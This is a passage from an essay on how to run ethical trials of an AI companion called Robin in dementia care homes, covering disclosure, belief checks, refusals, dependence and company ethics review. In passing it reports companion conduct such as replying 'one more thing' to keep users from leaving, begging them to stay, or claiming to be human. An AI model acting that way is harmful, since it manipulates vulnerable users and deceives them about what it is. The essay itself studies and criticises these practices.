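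The homes could then compare three honest versions. In the first, Robin says it is a computer once, when it is first switched on. In the second, it says so in every greeting. In the third, every greeting also mentions something Robin cannot do, such as call a doctor or visit. All three versions should answer sincere questions truthfully. Everything else should stay the same, as it did when van Straten and colleagues varied what children heard about NAO. Residents may overhear each other's devices, so it would be better to assign each home a single version, though this requires more homes.

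To measure belief, an interviewer should ask residents to explain in their own words what Robin is. "Tell me about Robin" is a better opening than "Do you know Robin is a computer?", which gives away the answer. Later questions could ask where Robin is when it is quiet, or whether it could come to lunch. Two people should classify the answers as true, false, playful or uncertain, without knowing which version of Robin each resident had. Staff should also note actions that make sense only if Robin is a person, such as laying a place for it at the table. The interviewer should repeat the questions over several weeks and at different times of day.

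The team should measure trust and closeness separately, because the explanation of NAO reduced trust but had no clear effect on closeness. A general trust score could also mislead the team. If Robin cannot call for help, a resident who stops expecting it to has understood something important, but the score would count this as a loss.

The team should keep a separate log of refusals, including spoken ones, such as "not now", and the other signs of dissent that carers watch for, such as turning away or covering the device. For each refusal, they should record whether Robin stopped at once, asked again, expressed distress or started a new conversation soon afterwards. They should also report how many people declined to join and why. If a resident tries to end a conversation but then uses Robin for another hour, the team should not count that hour as a sign of enthusiasm.

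Testing for dependence requires measuring other parts of the resident's life, such as sleep, visits and activities, before Robin arrives. A planned break of two or three days halfway through the trial could reveal dependence while staff still have time to respond. Staff should end the break early if it causes serious distress.

The researchers should set the final date before they begin, remind residents of it and reduce use gradually. They should also stop the manufacturer from changing Robin's personality during the trial. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve after such updates, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes research in which similar updates caused separation distress. An update halfway through would be an unplanned ending for some residents and would make later results hard to interpret.

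Afterwards, the team should explain what they were comparing and correct any false beliefs they found, more than once if the resident forgets. A month later, they should ask residents how they now spend the time they used to spend with Robin, and what they remember Robin being. Kirk and colleagues offer a partial model. They held weekly debriefs and gave everyone an explanation and further resources at the end, but the people who had used the AI for a month gave their last answers at the final session, before they had lived without it.

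### How much one check can miss

Suppose Ruth has an 80% chance of understanding that Robin is a computer in each session, regardless of what she believed in the others. A researcher who checks once has an 80% chance of finding a correct belief and missing the problem. The chance that Ruth is right ten sessions in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one false belief is about 89%.

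Real sessions are rarely independent. If Ruth understood Robin yesterday, she is probably more likely to understand it today. In the table, her overall rate stays at 80%, but the length of time her beliefs last varies.

| Chance of being right again after being right | Chance that ten checks find at least one false belief |
|---|---|
| 80% (independent) | 89% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 100% (her belief never changes) | 20% |

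The second figure, for example, assumes an 80% chance of being right in the first session, then a 90% chance in each of the next nine, so the chance of ten correct beliefs in a row is 0.8 × 0.9⁹, or about 31%. In the last row, a resident is either always right or always wrong, so ten checks provide no more information than one. Checks spread over several weeks and times of day are usually more informative than ten on the same afternoon, because beliefs a few minutes apart are likely to be similar.

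More checks also produce more false alarms. If the interviewer mistakes a correct belief for a false one 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, someone who is never confused still has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks. The researchers should therefore report how often and in what circumstances each person seemed confused, as well as whether it ever happened.

### Simulated users, exposure to harm and the effect of asking

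Researchers can test a companion on simulated users without hurting anyone. A simulated Ruth could ask "Is that you, Anna?" in many different ways and show that the companion sometimes says yes, which would be a good reason to fix it before anyone meets it. But a language model told to act like someone with dementia can only imitate what people have written about dementia. It has no failing memory and no daughter whose visits it might turn down. If Robin passes, the researchers will know how it replies to a simulation, but they will still need to find out what residents understand.

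Researchers should not give residents a companion that claims to be human just to see how many believe it, or one that begs them to stay just to count how many do. The proposed trial avoids this by testing only versions the researchers could honestly recommend. They could learn about worse products from people who already use them, without exposing anyone new, though they would have to help anyone they found in trouble. They should start with people who can describe problems themselves, and include people with more severe dementia only with close supervision and clear rules for stopping. Excluding people with more severe dementia altogether would not protect them for long, since care homes can use companions without any trial.

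Asking about a belief can change it. A resident who has to explain Robin every week may start to think about what it is and end up better informed than someone who only uses it. Or the question may worry her. The researchers can measure this by randomly choosing some residents to answer every week and others only at the end. If the two groups' final answers differ, asking has had an effect. If weekly questions reduce confusion without causing distress, carers could keep asking them.

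### What ethics review could require of companies

Companies constantly compare versions of their products on live users, often without outside review. This is reasonable for the colour of a button, but less so for how a companion answers "I have to go". If a company judged the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested only by how long people stayed, it would choose "one more thing", which kept them about six times as long as a plain farewell.

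Short tests can also mislead companies about a companion's lasting appeal. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warmer AI 11 points more engaging than the colder one on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A company that tested each version once would overestimate how much users would keep liking the warmer one, and would not learn how they felt when it was time to stop.

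Small risks matter more when a product has many users. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, one extra person shows their dependency pattern. If the same rate applied to a company's customers, giving 100,000 of them the warmer version in a test would produce about 4,300 extra cases. The pattern may be mild, and the estimate may not apply to those customers, but a university committee would ask about a risk of that size.

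Lawmakers could require independent review for experiments that change a companion's claims about itself, its emotional warmth, its memory of the user or its response to refusals. Care homes could make it a condition of buying the product. Reviewers could reasonably ask a company to:

- get consent separately from the terms of service, and let people decline without losing their companion
- exclude children and people known to have dementia, unless the study has specific protections for them
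- measure false beliefs, ignored refusals and dependence as well as time spent
- decide in advance what level of harm would stop the experiment
- tell participants afterwards what it changed, and help anyone who finds it hard to go back
- publish the results, including those that make the product look bad.

Companies will rightly object that review is slow and that users behave differently when they know about an experiment. But a committee could approve a whole class of low-risk changes at once, and people can agree to take part without knowing which version they will get. The MIT and OpenAI study shows that a large developer can do research with review and consent. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's account of the research, the two organisations obtained approval from a review board, registered their questions in advance and asked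 participants for explicit consent.
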